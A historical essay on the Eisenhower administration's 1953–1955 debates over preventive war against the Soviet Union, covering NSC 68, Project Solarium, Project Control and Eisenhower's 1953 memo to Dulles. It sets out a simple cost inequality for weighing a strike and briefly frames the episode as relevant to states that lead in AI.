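# Eisenhower's Refusal of Preventive War Against the Soviet Union, and What It Implies for a Lead in AI

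## What is preventive war, and why did it tempt the United States?

Between 1953 and early 1955, President Dwight D. Eisenhower's government debated what to do about its shrinking military advantage over the Soviet Union. The United States had more nuclear weapons and better means of delivering them. But the Soviet arsenal was growing, and American officials expected that within a few years it could devastate the United States, however many weapons the Americans had. Some of them wanted to act before then. Eisenhower raised the possibility himself more than once, but he ultimately refused to start a war to keep the Soviet Union from gaining that ability. Historians still disagree about his reasons. The episode is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because a state that leads in AI may fear that rivals will catch up and may wonder whether to act while it is still ahead.

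Preventive war is a war started now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, describes it as a strategy of using force to forestall an adverse shift in the balance of power between two states. Its logic is "better now than later". In Levy's account, the declining state fights over power itself and what the rival might do with it, and any dispute over a border or an ally is secondary.

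A pre-emptive strike, by contrast, is an attack launched because a government believes that the enemy is about to attack. A government that pre-empts faces forces that already exist and seem ready to move, and it would rather have no war at all, whereas one that starts a preventive war wants to fight soon because it expects a worse war later. Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, takes an example of each from Israel. In 1967 Israel attacked Egyptian troops who were massing in the Sinai. This is the standard example of pre-emption, though historians have since disputed how close Egypt was to attacking. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that was still under construction. Iraq had no bomb, but Israel feared what the reactor would make possible years later. Levy calls a single raid like this a limited preventive strike, and warns that it can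 grow into a full war if the target hits back.

Governments tend to blur the words "preventive" and "pre-emptive", usually in a way that makes them look better. In 2002 the Bush administration described its policy towards Iraq as pre-emption, although Silverstone shows that supporters of the war acknowledged they had no evidence of an impending Iraqi attack.

### Why a rising rival cannot reassure

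War harms both sides, so a rising state and a declining one would seem to have good reason to strike a bargain instead. The rising state could promise never to use its future strength to demand more than it has today. If the declining state could rely on that promise, it would have no reason to fight.

The rising state makes the promise while it is weak but has to keep it once it is strong, when it would gain by breaking it. No court or police force can enforce the promise. The declining state can foresee all this, so it discounts the promise from the start. The rising state's present leaders may be sincere and still be unable to bind themselves ten years on, let alone their successors. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and Levy cites James Fearon and Robert Powell for the formal versions, in which it is one of only two or three ways that rational states end up at war.

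American officials in 1950 thought agreements with the Soviet Union would be even harder to rely on than agreements with rivals in general. They presumed that Moscow would sign only where it expected to gain by cheating, and the country was too closed for them to detect the cheating.

Levy lists the conditions that strengthen the motive for preventive war, and the Soviet Union met nearly all of them. The motive grows with the size, speed and permanence of the expected shift in power. It also grows when the rival is about to cross a military threshold, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. It is stronger in a world of two great powers, because the declining one has fewer partners to turn to and no third great power to fear if the war weakens it. It is also stronger when the declining power expects its rival to exploit its new position.

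However, a state has less reason to fight if it can secure itself by other means, and the United States had allies and a far larger economy. Official estimates for 1949 put American national product at $255 billion and Soviet national product at about $65 billion, so the United States could hope to outlast its rival.

Political leaders have career reasons to delay a preventive war. A leader who strikes is held responsible for the war, whereas one who waits can leave the consequences to a successor. Levy contrasts this with the finding from psychology that people take bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Leaders who see their country's position slipping may therefore be more willing to fight than their career interests would suggest.

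### The decision as a calculation

Four quantities are enough to describe the choice. Let *p* be the chance of a later war if the state waits, and *r* the chance of a later war even if it strikes, since the rival may survive, rebuild and return. C-now is the harm from striking, including everything the rival and its friends do in reply, and C-later is the harm from the later war.

A state that waits faces an expected cost of *p* × C-later. A state that strikes pays C-now for certain and still runs the remaining risk, *r* × C-later. Striking is cheaper only if

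C-now + *r* × C-later < *p* × C-later,

or, after moving the second term across,

**C-now < (*p* − *r*) × C-later.**

So a strike is worth no more than the danger it removes. If the rival is as likely to fight after the strike as before it, *p* − *r* is zero and a strike is not worthwhile, however likely or terrible the later war would be.

An invented example shows how the choice depends on each guess. Suppose a later war would cause a state losses of 100 units, and a strike now would cut the chance of that war from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. The strike would then reduce the expected losses from a later war by 30 units. If the strike itself causes losses of 20, striking is better, because the total is 20 + 10 = 30, against 40 for waiting. If the rival can hit back, so that the strike causes losses of 50, the total becomes 60 and waiting is better. If the strike's losses stay at 20 but the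 rival can rebuild, so that the chance of a later war falls only to 30 per cent, the total is 50 and waiting is again better. Levy likewise argues that if the adversary can rebuild within a few years, the benefit of a strike may be too brief to justify the risk.

The result depends most on the guess for *p*. If *p* is 100 per cent and *r* is back at 10, the right-hand side rises to 90, so even the strike with losses of 50 is clearly worthwhile. Most arguments for preventive war include this step, usually as the claim that war is coming anyway. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, whom Levy quotes as calling preventive war "like suicide for fear of death", distrusted it for that reason. In a passage Silverstone quotes, he objected that he could not look into Providence's cards.

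The inequality leaves out the harm that waiting can do without a war, since a stronger rival can extract concessions by threat alone. It also leaves out who would suffer the losses, and those in C-now might fall mainly on allies or on the rival's civilians. A person who thinks it wrong to kill millions of people because of a forecast would oppose preventive war even if the total favoured it. The inequality is still useful for seeing where people disagreed, because most of the American debate from 1945 onwards was about one or another of its four terms.

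### A monopoly with few bombs

The United States alone had atomic weapons from 1945 until August 1949, so the Soviet Union could not have retaliated with atomic bombs against American cities. Within months of the end of the Second World War, according to Silverstone, an intelligence committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), the heads of the armed services, recommended an atomic strike on the Soviet Union if its industrial and scientific progress pointed to a capacity for an "eventual attack". Such a strike would have been purely preventive because it would have been a response to Soviet progress rather than to a hostile move.

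General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project that built the bomb, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were "ruthlessly realistic", it would let no country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any that began to. Groves was describing what ruthlessness would require, so Silverstone goes a little beyond his words in counting him as an advocate of preventive war.

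Two civilians made a moral case for preventive war. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned to ban the bomb, believed at this time that war between the great powers was inevitable. By Silverstone's account, he concluded that an American attack before the Soviets had the weapon would do very little harm compared with a nuclear war fought by both sides. The American anti-communist writer James Burnham argued that if a sudden blow would save lives and shorten the war, striking it was "morally obligatory". He also assumed that war would come in any case. Both men had set *p* at or near certainty, and if that is granted, their conclusion is hard to resist. Henry Stimson, who had been Secretary of War when the bombs fell on Japan, did not accept that assumption. He called the idea of preventive war "worse than nonsense" and thought Americans would be "tragically miscast"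 as conquerors.

The United States, however, hardly had the means for preventive war, as figures gathered by Silverstone show. In April 1947 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told President Harry Truman that the country had no bomb ready for immediate use. In July the stockpile stood at 13. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, when the Soviets blockaded the western half of the city, the Secretary of Defense and the Air Force chief of staff asked Truman to consider a war plan named Broiler, which called for more than 100 bombs. The United States had about 50 bombs and 32 B-29 bombers to carry them.

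More bombs might not have been enough. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) cites the Harmon Report, a study released by the Joint Chiefs in 1949 on the likely effect of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. The report estimated that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might stiffen it. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The monopoly protected American cities but not Paris or Brussels, and the harm to allies already made C-now high in the calculation.

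Even so, planners were drawn to striking first. No defence could stop every bomber, so the surest way to survive an atomic attack was to destroy the enemy's aircraft and factories before they could be used. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, led by the physicist Karl Compton, made this argument to the Joint Chiefs in its final report. It urged the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" and to be ready to take offensive measures before an enemy could inflict serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, so that Truman would notice them, and acknowledged that the choice was his. In a covering letter, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal pointed to the board's proposal for a law that would redefine aggression and require the President, after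 consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

Gentile reads this as a request for preventive war in softer language, but the documents he quotes are more ambiguous. A blow against an "incipient attack" could mean striking bombers as they warm up on a runway, which is pre-emption, or striking a factory that will produce bombs in three years, which is prevention. Nobody defined where one ended and the other began, though much depended on it. Gentile himself notes that preventive war never became official policy.

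Truman did not take up the offer. He pursued a plan for international control of atomic energy and ordered no crash programme to build the force that a preventive war would have needed. We can't know whether conscience held him back in these years because, as Silverstone argues, the country had too few weapons for its moral limits to be tested. Truman also wrongly expected the United States to stay far ahead for a long time, so he felt no pressure to use its advantage.

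### NSC 68 and the year of decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American aircraft detected evidence of the test in September, and Truman announced it at once (Poole 1998, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*). On 31 January 1950 he approved work towards a hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the bombs of 1945, and ordered a review of the country's whole strategy. A small group from the State and Defense Departments, chaired by Paul Nitze of the State Department, wrote the review in six weeks. Dated 7 April 1950, it became *NSC 68*, a paper of the National Security Council, the President's committee for foreign and defence policy.

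According to Silverstone, NSC 68 estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 20 bombs in mid-1950 and would have 200 by mid-1954, when they could expect to land at least 100 on American targets. If American programmes stayed as they were, a decisive surprise attack would be possible by then. Eisenhower's advisers still faced that forecast when they debated preventive war in 1953 and 1954.

Nitze's group set out four courses: carry on as before, withdraw into isolation, go to war, or build up strength quickly. Supporters of war held that the Soviet Union was already waging war by other means, and that free countries might never mobilise properly without the pressure of a real war. The group called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" but rejected it on two grounds.

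The first argument against preventive war was military. An atomic attack would do great damage but would not make Moscow surrender, and Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia. The long war that followed would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe. The second argument was moral. A surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, and those doubts would make it hard to build a decent international order afterwards. Victory would bring the United States "little if at all closer" to winning the contest of ideas.

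Silverstone presents this passage as a bold moral statement, and its language is moral. But his long quotation omits the military paragraph, which comes first in the original and would have counted against war by itself. The moral argument was also partly practical, because the drafters objected that the peace after a corrosive war would not hold. In the terms of the calculation, they thought C-now was very high and *r* would stay high even after a victory. They proposed a rapid build-up of military and economic strength to change *p*. If the West grew strong enough, the danger date of 1954 would move later, and the Soviet system might change in the time gained.

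NSC 68 rejected preventive war but allowed a pre-emptive strike. Nitze's group would still accept an attack that was plainly "in the nature of a counter-attack", meaning an answer to a Soviet blow already on its way or about to fall. NSC 68 added in parentheses that landing the first blow mattered more and more with modern weapons, so American forces should try to strike before the Soviet blow arrived. Eisenhower adopted both the rejection of preventive war and the acceptance of pre-emption.

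### Matthews, Anderson and Truman's answer

On 25 June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea, and American troops were soon fighting there. Many in Washington suspected a wider war was near. Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson privately argued for preventive war, and two other officials did so publicly.

Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, was an Omaha lawyer and fervent anti-communist with no background in strategy. On 25 August he spoke at the Boston naval shipyard to a crowd that Time magazine put at 100,000. According to the summary on the web page *What Are We Waiting For?*, which reproduces documents from the controversy, Matthews said the American revolutionaries had become "aggressors for freedom" by starting a war. He asked Americans to become "aggressors for peace" and to accept any sacrifice, including "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

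Matthews made an odd argument for preventive war. He spoke of forcing the world into peace, a larger aim than stopping one rival from arming, and did not base his case on a closing gap in weapons. Members of the public wrote to support him, and one New Yorker sent him the lyrics of a marching song. According to the page's commentary, many of these supporters believed the bomb could win any war and did not know how few bombs the country had.

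A few days after Matthews spoke, Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, told a reporter that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". He had been teaching the theory behind the remark for years. As the main author of a post-war survey of the bombing of Japan, he had argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy another country, so destroying that force before it is used is defence, not aggression. This definition removes the distinction between preventive and pre-emptive war, because a state that fears a rival's arms programme can decide that the programme is intended to destroy it and treat it as an attack already under way.

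The Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed Anderson from his post. Time reported soon afterwards that Anderson was commanding a technical training wing in Texas that trained aircraft mechanics. Matthews angered Truman but kept his office until the following year, when Truman nominated him as ambassador to Ireland, his grandparents' country, according to Time's *The Administration Off to Ireland*.

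Truman answered in a broadcast on 1 September 1950 (Truman Library, 1950). The seventh of his eight statements of American purpose was that the country does not believe in "aggressive or preventive war", which he called "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries". He later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." George Marshall, who replaced Johnson at the Defense Department that September, argued that the moral advantage of refusing to attack outweighed any military gain from attacking.

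Silverstone takes these words as the best evidence from the early Cold War that moral objections shaped policy. They are strong evidence of what Truman wanted the United States to stand for, but weaker evidence of what decided the question, because Truman also had a practical reason to disown his Navy Secretary, who had just called for a large war. Truman hoped to keep the war in Korea small. In the same list, he said that he did not want it to grow into a general war, meaning an all-out war with the Soviet Union, and he appealed to the Chinese people to stay out.

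He did not close the subject, either. China entered the Korean War that autumn. In *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, Ojserkis describes a winter of near panic, when cities marked out air-raid shelters and some of Truman's opponents favoured a preventive strike on the Soviet Union. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, a senior official, warned the President that the Soviets would have complete command of the world situation by 1953, if not 1952.

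Truman responded mainly by rearming. Military budgets nearly tripled in two years, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), whose bombers would have delivered an atomic attack, grew into a very large force. In 1948 the United States had too few bombs and aircraft for preventive war to be more than a theoretical question, but that shortage was over when Eisenhower took office in January 1953. The Soviet Union was also gaining the means to retaliate with atomic weapons, so a strike became more dangerous for the United States with each year of delay, and anyone who wanted one had reason to hurry.

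The main dates, from the end of the monopoly to the formal decision, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb and ends the American monopoly. |
| January 1950 | Truman approves work towards a hydrogen bomb and orders a review of strategy. |
| April 1950 | The authors of NSC 68 reject preventive war and name 1954 as the year of danger. |
| August–September 1950 | Matthews and Anderson call for preventive war; Truman disowns the idea on the radio. |
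| August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests a thermonuclear device. |
| September 1953 | Eisenhower writes to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that duty to future generations might require starting a war. |
| October 1953 | Eisenhower approves NSC 162/2, the policy paper behind his "New Look" in defence. |
| June 1954 | Eisenhower asks the National Security Council whether the country should now get ready to fight the Soviet Union. |
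| August 1954 | Eisenhower tells a press conference that preventive war is an impossibility. |
| December 1954 | The Council debates NSC 5440, a draft policy paper with an explicit rejection of preventive war. |
| January 1955 | Eisenhower approves the final version as NSC 5501. |

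## Who urged action in 1953 and 1954, and what did they propose?

Less than four months after taking office, Eisenhower ordered a comparison of strategies towards the Soviet Union. Over the following year, diplomats and officers produced proposals that ranged from a firmer version of Truman's policy to a deliberate war. Most rested on the forecast that the Soviet Union would be able to devastate the United States within a few years. They differed on what to do in the time left and how much risk of general war to accept.

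The table lists the proposals roughly in order of the force they involved. Only the last three included preventive war, and two of those would have given the Soviet Union a chance to give way first.

| Proposal | Date | What the United States would do | Preventive war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Solarium, Task Force A | Summer 1953 | Contain Soviet power, strengthen allies and wait for the Soviet threat to decline | No |
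| Project Solarium, Task Force B | Summer 1953 | Threaten general war if Soviet-bloc forces cross a declared line | No |
| Advice of the Joint Chiefs | May–June 1954 | Stop negotiating and confront Moscow over any further expansion | No, but more risk of general war |
| Project Solarium, Task Force C | Summer 1953 | Break up the Soviet bloc by political, covert and limited military pressure | No, but much more risk of general war |
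| Air Force staff study | August 1953 | Be ready, before the lead disappears, for decisions that might bring general war | Left open |
| Deadline for concessions | Dropped before Solarium began | Demand Soviet concessions by a set date and go to war if Moscow refuses | Yes, after a refusal |
| Project Control | 1953–54 | Coerce Moscow from the air, first with overflights and then with atomic attacks | Yes, in its second phase |
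| Advance Study Group paper | 1954 | Consider deliberately bringing on a war | Yes |

### Project Solarium

The comparison began with a conversation between Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in the White House solarium, which gave the project its name. Hudson (2023), in *Solarium at 70*, traces the date usually given for the conversation, 8 May 1953, to a magazine article published three years later. Eisenhower wanted separate teams to argue for rival strategies in front of him. The teams worked at the National War College in Washington. Eisenhower also wanted secrecy, and the plan attached to Eisenhower (1953), *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*, included a cover story that the group was a board reviewing national security education. Outside experts advising the teams would be told only that they were helping with a War College project.

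The planners had also considered a harder course, in which the United States would set the Soviet Union a deadline for concessions and go to war if it refused, but they dropped this option before the teams began work. The Soviet leaders could have avoided war by making the concessions. If they had refused, the United States would have had to back down or attack a country that was not about to attack it.

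That left three courses, one for each team. Each team had about six weeks to make the best case for its assigned course, so the reports do not necessarily show what the members believed. The teams presented their conclusions on 16 July. *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (Lay, 1953) summarised them for the Council two weeks later.

George Kennan, the diplomat who had formulated the policy of containment for Truman, led Task Force A. The team had instructions to assume that time could favour the West, and that if the free countries built up their strength and maintained it for years, Soviet power would decline until it no longer threatened them. Kennan's team thought that the risk of general war was "not high" and that its policy would not increase it. This was the mildest course, but the instructions still allowed the United States to resist Soviet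 expansion by military means "even at the grave risk of general war". The team estimated the long-run cost at about $40 billion a year and thought the economy could sustain it for ten years or more.

Task Force B, under Major General James McCormack of the Air Force, proposed drawing a line around the Soviet bloc. If Soviet or allied communist forces advanced across it, the United States would treat the advance as the start of general war and use its full power. It would announce the policy publicly, preferably through a joint resolution of Congress, so that Moscow could not mistake it. The policy covered open military aggression but not a "trifling border incident". If local communists seized power in a country on the American side of the line, the United States would decide for itself what to do.

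McCormack's team thought that atomic weapons left the country with two choices. It could fight a preventive war while it had a wide lead, or adopt the policy most likely to secure a long peace. The team chose the long peace, on the assumption that changes inside the Soviet bloc could be made to serve the West. It believed that a clear threat would make general war less likely, but accepted that if the threat failed, an invasion that might have led to a limited war like the one in Korea would lead to a general one. Watson (1998), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953–1954*, quotes the team's view of the alternative, a series of "costly small wars none of which seems to lead anywhere except to another one".

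Task Force C, under Vice Admiral Richard Conolly, had to argue for rollback, a policy of detaching countries from Soviet control instead of only stopping Soviet expansion. The team believed that time "has been working against us". It estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to deal the United States a destructive blow in five years, so its plan gave the United States specific tasks to carry out by 1958 and looser guidelines to follow until 1965. The team hoped that by then the countries of Eastern Europe would be free, or disaffected enough to weaken the Soviet Union.

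Conolly's team accepted more risk of general war than existing policy allowed. Under that policy, officials were to reduce Soviet power "without unduly risking a general war", so they had to reject any step that made war too likely. The team replaced this phrase with "without, however, initiating general war", which would let officials take such a step as long as the United States did not start the war itself.

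The team proposed that the United States attack communist organisations around the world, openly and secretly, and press for Soviet troops to leave East Germany and Austria. Chinese Nationalist forces, based on Taiwan, would blockade the Chinese coast and seize the island of Hainan. If the fighting in Korea continued, American forces would use atomic weapons there and extend the air and sea war to China. The team expected American allies to oppose the plan, so the United States would reveal all of it to them only gradually, as it achieved successes.

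Watson records that Conolly's team, Task Force C, rejected both a preventive war against the Soviet Union and an ultimatum to it, while admitting that its policy might make general war more likely in the short run. But the task force was willing to have a partner strike first at China, the Soviet Union's main ally, and to count on Moscow staying out.

Task Force A and Task Force C disagreed mainly about whether the Soviet system could change. On 16 July, Conolly's team said that the United States could not keep living with the Soviet threat, and that the Soviet Union would not fall apart by itself but "must and can be shaken apart". Kennan's team saw signs of evolution in recent events; Stalin had died in March. It also asked what the Americans would put in place of the Soviet government if they won a war, since it could see no group of Russians able to form a democratic one. In terms of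 the earlier calculation, Kennan's team thought that waiting might lower *p*, the chance of a later war, and that even a victory might leave *r*, the chance of war after a strike, uncomfortably high.

If Soviet aims really were fixed, Conolly's team had a strong case for hurrying, because every year of Soviet growth would make the same hostile government more dangerous. But the team's argument also required the Soviet leaders to be cautious enough to let their bloc break up without going to war, even though they were supposedly too dangerous to live with indefinitely. The team answered that a dictatorship run by a small minority was basically unstable. However, instability might just as easily have made the leaders more willing to fight.

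Task Force C also argued that its programme would be cheaper in the long run. It would cost about $60 billion in each of the first two years, well above Task Force A's figure, but less than $45 billion a year by 1958. The team reasoned that neither of the other courses would end the Cold War, so the country would have to keep paying for it. In this argument, the burden that delay would pass to later generations was mostly financial. In his September letter to Dulles, Eisenhower asked the graver question of whether duty to those generations might require starting a war.

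On 30 July the Council decided to combine parts of the three reports in a new policy. The National Park Service's *Project Solarium* describes the result as a mixture of the first two courses, whereas Watson says it also included some of Task Force C's aggressive actions. Both agree that the Council did not adopt rollback. Watson thinks the price of rollback alone practically guaranteed its rejection.

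### The Air Force after the Soviet thermonuclear test

The Soviet Union tested its thermonuclear device on 12 August 1953, less than two weeks after the Council's decision. Watson judges that the test did not immediately threaten the American margin of superiority. But it brought closer what officials called atomic plenty, when the Soviet Union would have enough nuclear weapons to devastate the United States, no matter how many the United States had. Eisenhower's October policy paper, NSC 162/2, called for certain actions before both sides reached that point.

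In *The Origins of Overkill*, a history of American nuclear planning, David Rosenberg describes an Air Force staff study from the same month as the test, titled "The Coming National Crisis". The study argued that the United States would soon find itself in a position it could not manage militarily. Before that happened, it would have to choose between trusting the restraint of the Soviet leaders and being ready for decisions that might involve general war. This fell short of a call to attack, because a country can be ready for a war without starting one. But the study put a time limit on the choice, which a government that only meant to defend itself would not have needed.

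Their argument was a serious one, because the commitment problem meant that no Soviet promise could have answered it. Once a rival can destroy a country, that country depends on the rival's judgement for as long as the weapons exist. But the Soviet Union had depended on American judgement in much the same way for several years, and the United States had not attacked it. Anyone who thought dependence on Moscow intolerable had to show that Soviet leaders would behave worse than American leaders had.

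### Project Control

The most elaborate plan came from Colonel Raymond Sleeper, who taught at the Air War College in Alabama. *Project Control* (Dean, 1984) dates Sleeper's interest to 1948, when he heard Kennan and another Soviet specialist, Charles Bohlen, object to an Air Force plan for atomic attacks on Soviet cities. Kennan warned that after such attacks the Russians would see Americans as barbarians and fight on indefinitely. Sleeper concluded that the Air Force had a war plan the government might not use, and began looking for ways to get political results from air power without destroying cities.

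Sleeper took as his model Britain's use of aircraft in the 1920s and 1930s to control rebellious tribes in the Middle East, which was cheaper than sending ground troops. He drew five requirements from this experience. The United States would need air superiority, detailed intelligence about the target country, clear aims that its forces could achieve, and constant communication with the enemy's leaders, both open and secret. The fifth requirement was that the group in control of the country be able to accept American terms. If the existing rulers would not accept them, another group might have to take their place.

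Project Control began work in August 1953 with two officers, four civilians and a stenographer. More than 100 officers studying at Air University, the college's parent institution, eventually took part, and academics such as Merle Fainsod of Harvard and Walt Rostow of MIT reviewed the work. Dean also lists General Anderson, who had lost command of the college in 1950 over his remarks, among the project's outside advisers. The team first studied whether the Western powers could have used air control to restrain Germany and Japan in the 1930s or to shorten the war. Then it wrote three volumes on the Soviet Union.

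The plan for the Soviet Union had three phases, which the team called persuasion, pressure and administration. In the persuasion phase, American aircraft would patrol near the Soviet frontier and fly over Soviet territory, first near its edges and later deep inside. The flights would gather intelligence and show Moscow that the United States had moved from a defensive posture to an offensive one. The team expected American atomic superiority to frighten the Soviet leaders, and thought diplomats could use that fear to secure German unification and the dismantling of the Iron Curtain.

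If persuasion failed, the United States would move to pressure, beginning an atomic offensive mainly against military targets, above all the Soviet long-range air force. It would increase the pressure by steps, rather than destroy the Soviet Union in one blow, until Moscow negotiated on terms favourable to the United States. In the administration phase, air power would help police the country if occupation became necessary. The team had studied the army, the Communist Party, the peasants, the national minorities and other groups in Soviet society, partly to find people who might form a new government.

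The persuasion phase was coercion by threat and risked war. The pressure phase was preventive war. The United States would have started it while it still had the advantage, because Soviet leaders had refused its political demands, even if no Soviet attack was imminent. The team also recommended redefining aggression to include clear signs of aggressive preparations. Dean calls the response to such signs a pre-emptive strike, but the definition could stretch to cover a distant arms programme, as Anderson's did.

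Sleeper's officers assumed that the United States would lead in nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them until at least 1957. After that they expected nuclear parity, in which neither side can expect to gain from having a larger or better arsenal, and they thought parity would end America's ability to coerce. Their best argument was that the country had a chance to settle the conflict, perhaps without a full-scale war, and that the chance would not return.

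The team argued for some time about what the Soviet leaders wanted. Some members thought they aimed above all at world conquest, but the majority concluded that their first priority was to preserve the communist regime and the security of Russia. The plan depended on this conclusion, since only leaders who wanted to survive could be frightened into concessions. But the conclusion also weakened the case for acting soon, because the threat of retaliation might deter such leaders from attacking in 1960 as well as in 1954. It also meant that they had strong reason to resist a plan to replace their regime.

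The British example was also a poor guide to a war with the Soviet Union, because the Soviet air force could hit back, while the tribes had no bombers to send against London. A gradual offensive would have given the Soviets time to retaliate. To be safe, the Americans would have had to destroy nearly all Soviet long-range bombers at the outset, which is hard to combine with raising the pressure in steps.

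Sleeper presented the results in person because the full studies ran to several thousand pages. On 24 May 1954, he briefed the Air Force's senior commanders at a conference in Florida, including Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC, and Nathan Twining, the chief of staff. The commander of Air University reported that the Secretary of the Air Force wanted the briefing to go to the White House at once. He also wrote that the generals were reassured that the university was doing well at planning for World War III.

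In the following months Sleeper briefed Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson and CIA director Allen Dulles. He also briefed Robert Cutler, who ran the National Security Council's work for the President, and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Some listeners saw great potential in the idea and others thought it unworkable. Radford was enthusiastic and wanted to push the plan all the way to the White House, though he was unsure how the government's leaders would receive it. He believed the United States had the military strength to carry it out, but thought it would be practical only if the allies agreed unanimously, which was very unlikely.

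Project Control never became policy. Sleeper went back to a bomber unit in 1954, and without him the proposals soon faded. Dean, himself an Air Force officer, admired the project as creative thinking but found it hard to imagine the United States adopting so aggressive a strategy. He also points out that the plan was outside the Air Force mainstream, since most officers relied on the threat of a massive atomic attack to deter war. The generals' warm reception therefore shows that senior officers would listen to a plan that included preventive war, but not that the Air Force as a whole wanted one.

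### The Joint Chiefs and the Advance Study Group

The Joint Chiefs also warned that time was short, but more cautiously. In an appraisal of 21 May 1954, three days before Sleeper's briefing in Florida, they predicted that both countries would reach atomic plenty before 1959. Each might then be afraid to start a general war. This did not reassure the Chiefs, who thought that the Soviet Union, protected by its own weapons, could work towards world domination through a series of local aggressions, and that the United States and its allies lacked the means to resist all of them on the spot.

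On this argument, the closing window mattered even if the Soviet Union never attacked the United States, because mutual fear could prevent a general war and still leave the Soviet Union free to win smaller contests one after another. The Chiefs asked for more air defence, stronger striking forces and a larger industrial base for mobilisation. They did not ask for a war, and the argument did not imply that the United States should start one.

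The Chiefs went further in a paper they sent to Wilson on 23 June. They advised the United States to stop seeking agreements with the Soviet Union until Moscow showed a real change of attitude, for instance by freeing Eastern Europe or signing peace treaties with Germany and Austria. The United States should also soon convince the Soviet leaders that any new aggression would bring a response that gravely endangered their regime. The Chiefs accepted that the United States might have to act without some of its allies. When the Council discussed the matter, Dulles conceded their logic but thought it unrealistic to expect the allies to stay with a country that took such a hard line while fear of nuclear war was growing. The Council agreed with him and voted to explore disarmament.

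The frankest proposal came from the Joint Chiefs' Advance Study Group, which in 1954, by Rosenberg's account, proposed that the United States consider deliberately precipitating war with the Soviet Union before Soviet thermonuclear strength became a real threat. The group apparently grew out of a three-man commission that Eisenhower had set up as Army chief of staff. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Suggested Security Study Writer Says*, Harvard's president, James Conant, advised him in 1946 to free a few of his brightest young officers to think about long-range problems, and the Joint Chiefs took over the work in 1949.

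This was plainly preventive war. The group wanted to act soon so that the United States would fight while the Soviet Union was weaker, and it did not make war depend on an imminent attack or a rejected ultimatum. The best case for it was the argument Russell and Burnham had made in the 1940s, now applied to thermonuclear weapons, that the United States would suffer less by fighting early if war was coming anyway. But the United States would be causing the disaster it feared if war was not coming.

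The option that the group's paper raised for discussion went well beyond the Joint Chiefs' advice to Wilson. The Chiefs were divided. General Matthew Ridgway, who now led the Army, thought that starting a preventive war would demonstrate "utter moral bankruptcy" (quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The Army Looks to the Future*). Radford kept pressing for stronger action while the American advantage lasted, and he took that case to the Council in November.

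## Did Eisenhower seriously consider it?

Eisenhower never approved any of the plans for war his officers proposed in 1953 and 1954, but he raised the idea himself in private. In September 1953 he wrote to Dulles that the United States might have to consider starting a war. In December, according to British Prime Minister Winston Churchill, Eisenhower told him that acting before the Soviets caught up "ought to be considered". In June 1954 Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether the country should get ready to fight.

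The historian Marc Trachtenberg takes these statements as signs of real interest in preventive war. His article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89) examines American strategy as the nuclear lead shrank. The title refers to an advantage that loses value whether or not its owner uses it. Silverstone, who relies heavily on Trachtenberg, goes further and writes that the idea attracted Eisenhower's "active consideration". Other readers think Eisenhower was making his advisers face the consequences of their own views, or warning them about the cost of defence. The three sources differ in reliability. Eisenhower wrote the first himself, the second is Churchill's recollection of a conversation, and the third is an official's summary of a meeting.

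### The memorandum of September 1953

Eisenhower was replying to a paper that Dulles had sent him two days earlier, less than four weeks after the Soviet thermonuclear test. Dulles argued that no country, not even the United States, could match a powerful totalitarian state on its own resources, because tyrants could take from their people what an elected government could not. Trying to keep up, he wrote, would "bust us". He therefore proposed "a spectacular effort to relax world tensions on a global basis". This was unexpected from Dulles, who became famous a few months later for a speech on the deterrent of "massive retaliatory power".

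Eisenhower's reply of 8 September worked through what would happen if no such relaxation came about. The argument has five steps:

1. The Soviet leaders know how destructive the new weapons are. If they still refuse honest international control, Americans have to assume that they may use them aggressively.
2. The United States must then be ready at any moment to do more damage to the Soviet Union than it would suffer in return.
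3. This readiness would deter an attack, but the country might have to maintain it indefinitely.
4. The cost of an indefinite contest would drive the country either to war or into "some form of dictatorial government".
5. If those are the only two outcomes, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

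This differs from the usual case for preventive war, in which the declining state fears what its rival will do once it is strong. Eisenhower was also worried about what the contest would do to the United States, even if the Soviet Union never attacked. The calculation set out earlier has no place for that harm, but it is easy to add. Let G be the harm of losing free government, *q* the chance of losing it if the contest continues, and *s* the chance of losing it after a strike. Striking is then the cheaper course if

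**C-now < (*p* − *r*) × C-later + (*q* − *s*) × G.**

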